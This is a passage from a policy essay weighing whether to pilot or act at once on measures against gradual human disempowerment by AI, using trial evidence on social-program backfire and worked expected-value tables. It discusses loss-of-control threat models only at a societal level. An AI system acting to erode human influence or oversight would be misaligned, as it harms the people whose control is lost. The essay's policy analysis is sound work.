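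Chalmers also complains of a double standard. A doctor who gives an untested treatment to every patient faces few questions, while one who gives it to half of them, to find out whether it works, has to follow elaborate rules on consent. Governments apply a similar double standard when they demand evidence for a pilot but none for the policy they already have.

Liebman (2024), in *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail*, objects that pressing governments to favor evidence-based programs may do more harm than good. This could happen if agencies adopt programs whose first trial succeeded by luck, as many did with HOPE probation, and stop trying to improve their own. The objection applies less to McCord's proposal, because she asked for better testing of whatever programs agencies run, and a list of approved programs is only one possible use of the results.

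### The argument for waiting, premise by premise

The argument for applying Forrester's caution to AI disempowerment has three premises: social interventions often backfire, measures against disempowerment resemble those interventions, and waiting is safer than acting.

The best objection to the premise that social interventions often backfire comes from tallies of trial results. Two of the three tallies that counted harm separately found it in 3–7% of results, and null findings were far more common. A defender of the premise can argue that trials miss many harmful programs and most harm to outsiders, but the true rate could also be lower than the reported one, so this uncertainty can't establish that backfire is common. One can still defend the weaker premise that social interventions sometimes backfire and that their designers can't reliably predict which ones will.

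It is also doubtful that AI measures resemble the programs in the tallies. Most of those programs try to change individuals, and the best-studied causes of backfire, such as friends who reward bad behavior, have little to do with a tax on AI revenue. One reply is that AI measures resemble the systems Forrester had in mind, in which everyone affected by a policy reacts to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a nonlinear risk that arises from many agents, without a single culprit or defining event. This makes backfire plausible, but if AI measures are unlike programs for individuals, we also lose the best evidence about how often it happens, and the rate of harm could be well above or well below 3–7%.

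Waiting is safe only if the situation stays much the same in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence through existing trends and incentives, without any single transformative advance in AI, and that the loss could become effectively irreversible. Someone who prefers to wait can answer that a bad law is also hard to remove, and that people will know more in a few years. *Why do we need social singularity?* strengthens that answer by questioning the assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI, since a delay does less harm if progress slows. However, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. If so, a few years without a catastrophe would be poor evidence that waiting does little harm.

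The third premise therefore depends on how much of a measure's benefit a delay would destroy, compared with how much harm the delay would prevent.

### A worked example

Suppose a program has a 25% chance of doing 10 units of good and a probability p of doing 10 units of harm, and otherwise has no effect. Starting it immediately is worth 2.5 − 10p units on average.

If a pilot catches 80% of harmful measures and never rejects a good one, but the delay loses a share L of the benefit, piloting first is worth 2.5(1 − L) − 2p. It beats acting at once if 2.5L is less than 8p, or L is below 3.2p.

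If the chance of backfire is 10%, piloting is better as long as the delay reduces the benefit by less than 32%. If the chance is 3%, close to the share of harmful results in Welsh and Rocque's tally, that limit falls to about 10%. But it rises to 48% if the chance stays at 3% and the harm is 50 instead of 10. A government that knew only how often measures backfire, and not how badly, therefore couldn't tell whether to wait.

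The government could also adopt the measure at once and monitor its effects. Suppose it detects and stops 80% of harmful measures after they have done a quarter of the damage they would otherwise do. On average, 40% of the harm would remain, with 20% from the measures it misses and 20% from the damage the others do before it stops them.

| Size and chance of harm | Act at once | Act, watch and reverse | Pilot first, if delay is free | Highest L at which piloting beats acting at once | Highest L at which piloting beats acting and watching |
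|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, with p = 10% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 32% | 8% |
| 10, with p = 3% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 10% | 2% |
| 50, with p = 3% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 48% | 12% |

The case for piloting a measure first is much weaker when the measure is easy to reverse. Even with severe harm, a delay isn't worth it if it reduces the benefit by more than 12%. A permanent presumption against the measure means never acting, which is worth zero, so it loses in every row. It would beat acting at once only if p were above 25% for a harm of 10, or above 5% for a harm of 50.

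These figures assume an unusually good pilot. If a pilot caught only a sixth of harmful measures, about the rate at which the small drug treatment trial would detect a moderate harm, the 32% limit would fall to about 7%. Rejecting good measures weakens the case for a pilot just as much. At p = 3% and a harm of 10, running a pilot would be slightly worse than acting at once if it led the agency to reject one good measure in ten, even if the pilot took no time. An agency that required a statistically significant benefit from a small trial would reject far more than one in ten.

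The example also leaves out the cost of running the measure. If the measure costs 1 to run, and a pilot identifies every useless version and 80% of the harmful ones, the limit at p = 3% rises from 10% to about 39%. Most programs in the tallies had no detectable effect, so the money a pilot saves may be a better reason to wait than the harm it prevents.

The high stakes of AI don't by themselves justify either waiting or acting quickly, because they increase both the benefit of success and the harm from failure. If both were a thousand times larger, every limit in the table would stay the same. An advocate of waiting needs to show that a measure could do much more harm than good, and an advocate of acting quickly needs to show that the benefit is disappearing.

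### When the problem gets worse during the delay

If each year of delay eliminates a fixed share of the remaining benefit, the limits on L determine how long a pilot can last and still be better than acting immediately.

| Size and chance of harm | Benefit shrinks 2% a year | Benefit shrinks 10% a year | Benefit shrinks 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, with p = 10% | 19 years | 3.7 years | 13 months |
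| 10, with p = 3% | 5 years | 11 months | 3 months |
| 50, with p = 3% | 32 years | 6.2 years | 22 months |

The same figures apply if the benefit stays intact but has a 2%, 10% or 30% chance each year of being wiped out by a critical event. The French experiment measured displacement eight months after it began, so a trial like that would be short enough in every case but one. Testing Forrester's claims directly would take a ten-year trial of whole cities, which would be worth the wait only if the benefit shrank very slowly and the possible harm was frequent or severe.

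How fast the benefit shrinks depends partly on how quickly organizations replace people with AI and whether they could change back. A firm that dismisses its accountants can rehire some of them a year later, but if every firm does the same and young people stop training as accountants, changing back could take a decade. Similarly, a state that automates its tax office can restore human officials while it still depends on citizens' taxes and votes, but it may have little reason to do so once it no longer does. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the annual loss, and Kulveit and colleagues say prevention would require more research and data collection, among other things.

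This makes tracking human influence an easy measure to adopt without a pilot. Publishing AI's share of the economy separately costs little, and a government can stop at any time. The figures would also help it decide how long it can wait while it tests other measures. The statistics could still do harm if they reassured people about losses that the figures didn't measure.

### Measures that nobody can pilot or undo

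A single agency can test a rule requiring human review before the rest of the government adopts it. Pilots of guaranteed income are less informative because, while the economy still runs on human labor, they can't reproduce the one-sided dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Once millions of people rely on the payments, withdrawing them would be cruel and unpopular.

If a pilot can't catch the harm that matters, the choice is between acting and not acting. With a harm of 50, acting at once is worthwhile in the example only if p is below 5%. If the government can monitor the measure and reverse it as before, the limit rises to 12.5%. If it can't reverse the measure, it can only learn what has gone wrong, and the limit returns to 5%. A presumption against acting is most defensible in this last case, for measures such as constitutional changes that are hard to undo and could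 do far more harm than good.

Governments can make some of these measures easier to reverse. A law can expire after five years unless legislators renew it, and an independent body can hold the data on its effects so that the officials who run the program can't end the evaluation. The hardest part is choosing which effects to track. *'Dark logic'* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) describes models of how a program could cause harm, which can help with this choice. A model for a guaranteed income would include the possibility that recipients become less willing to criticize the government that pays them.

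### Small changes or systemic reform

The dispute between Stevenson and her critics bears on this choice because small changes are much easier to pilot and undo. Stevenson thinks nobody can pilot systemic reform, and she accepts that predictions about it rest on contested theories. MacDonald concludes that governments should stick to focused changes. He cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued that policy can't change most root causes of crime but can reduce crime without removing them. Limits on when teenagers may drive, for example, reduce crime by removing opportunities for it. MacDonald (2024), in *Criminal justice reform guided by evidence*, the published version of a 2022 lecture, also argues that programs based on social control guard against the small risk of a surge in serious violence. The same reasoning applies in the example's last row, where a rare but severe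 harm justifies more caution than a frequent mild one.

He is unfair to Stevenson in one respect, because she offers systemic reform as one of three options and doesn't tell reformers to give up trials. The Niskanen Center's *The Limits of Death Star Thinking* is more sympathetic to her and argues that some of the most valuable work on institutions is slow and hard to measure. If so, people doing that work would have trouble noticing harm in time to stop.

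If small improvements compound, as Chalfin argues in Vital City, ten successive reductions of 5% would cut a problem by 40%. But at the success rate in the survey of 122 crime trials, ten successes would take about 40 attempts, and the gains would have to last. Chalfin also compares evaluation to profit, which a business uses to decide whether to carry on. This comparison fits problems that don't change while people learn from their failures, so it fits gradual disempowerment less well if people have less influence after each round of learning.

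The larger difficulty is that small changes may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would require international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major interventions in society. A city can't pilot a treaty, but it can test some of the abilities a treaty would depend on, such as inspectors' ability to tell who really made a decision that a human official signed.

Faster testing would ease the conflict between caution and speed. The Vital City article on mandatory arrest argues that researchers should run trials more quickly and in more places, and that arrest policies would have been better from the start if lawmakers had seen all seven experiments first. Ten cities that each tested a rule on human review for one year would learn more about how it works in different places than one city that tested it for ten. If the benefit shrinks by 10% a year, waiting one year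 would lose 10% of it, while waiting ten would lose 65%. The shorter trials would miss any harm that took longer than a year to appear, so the cities would need to keep measuring after the rule spread.
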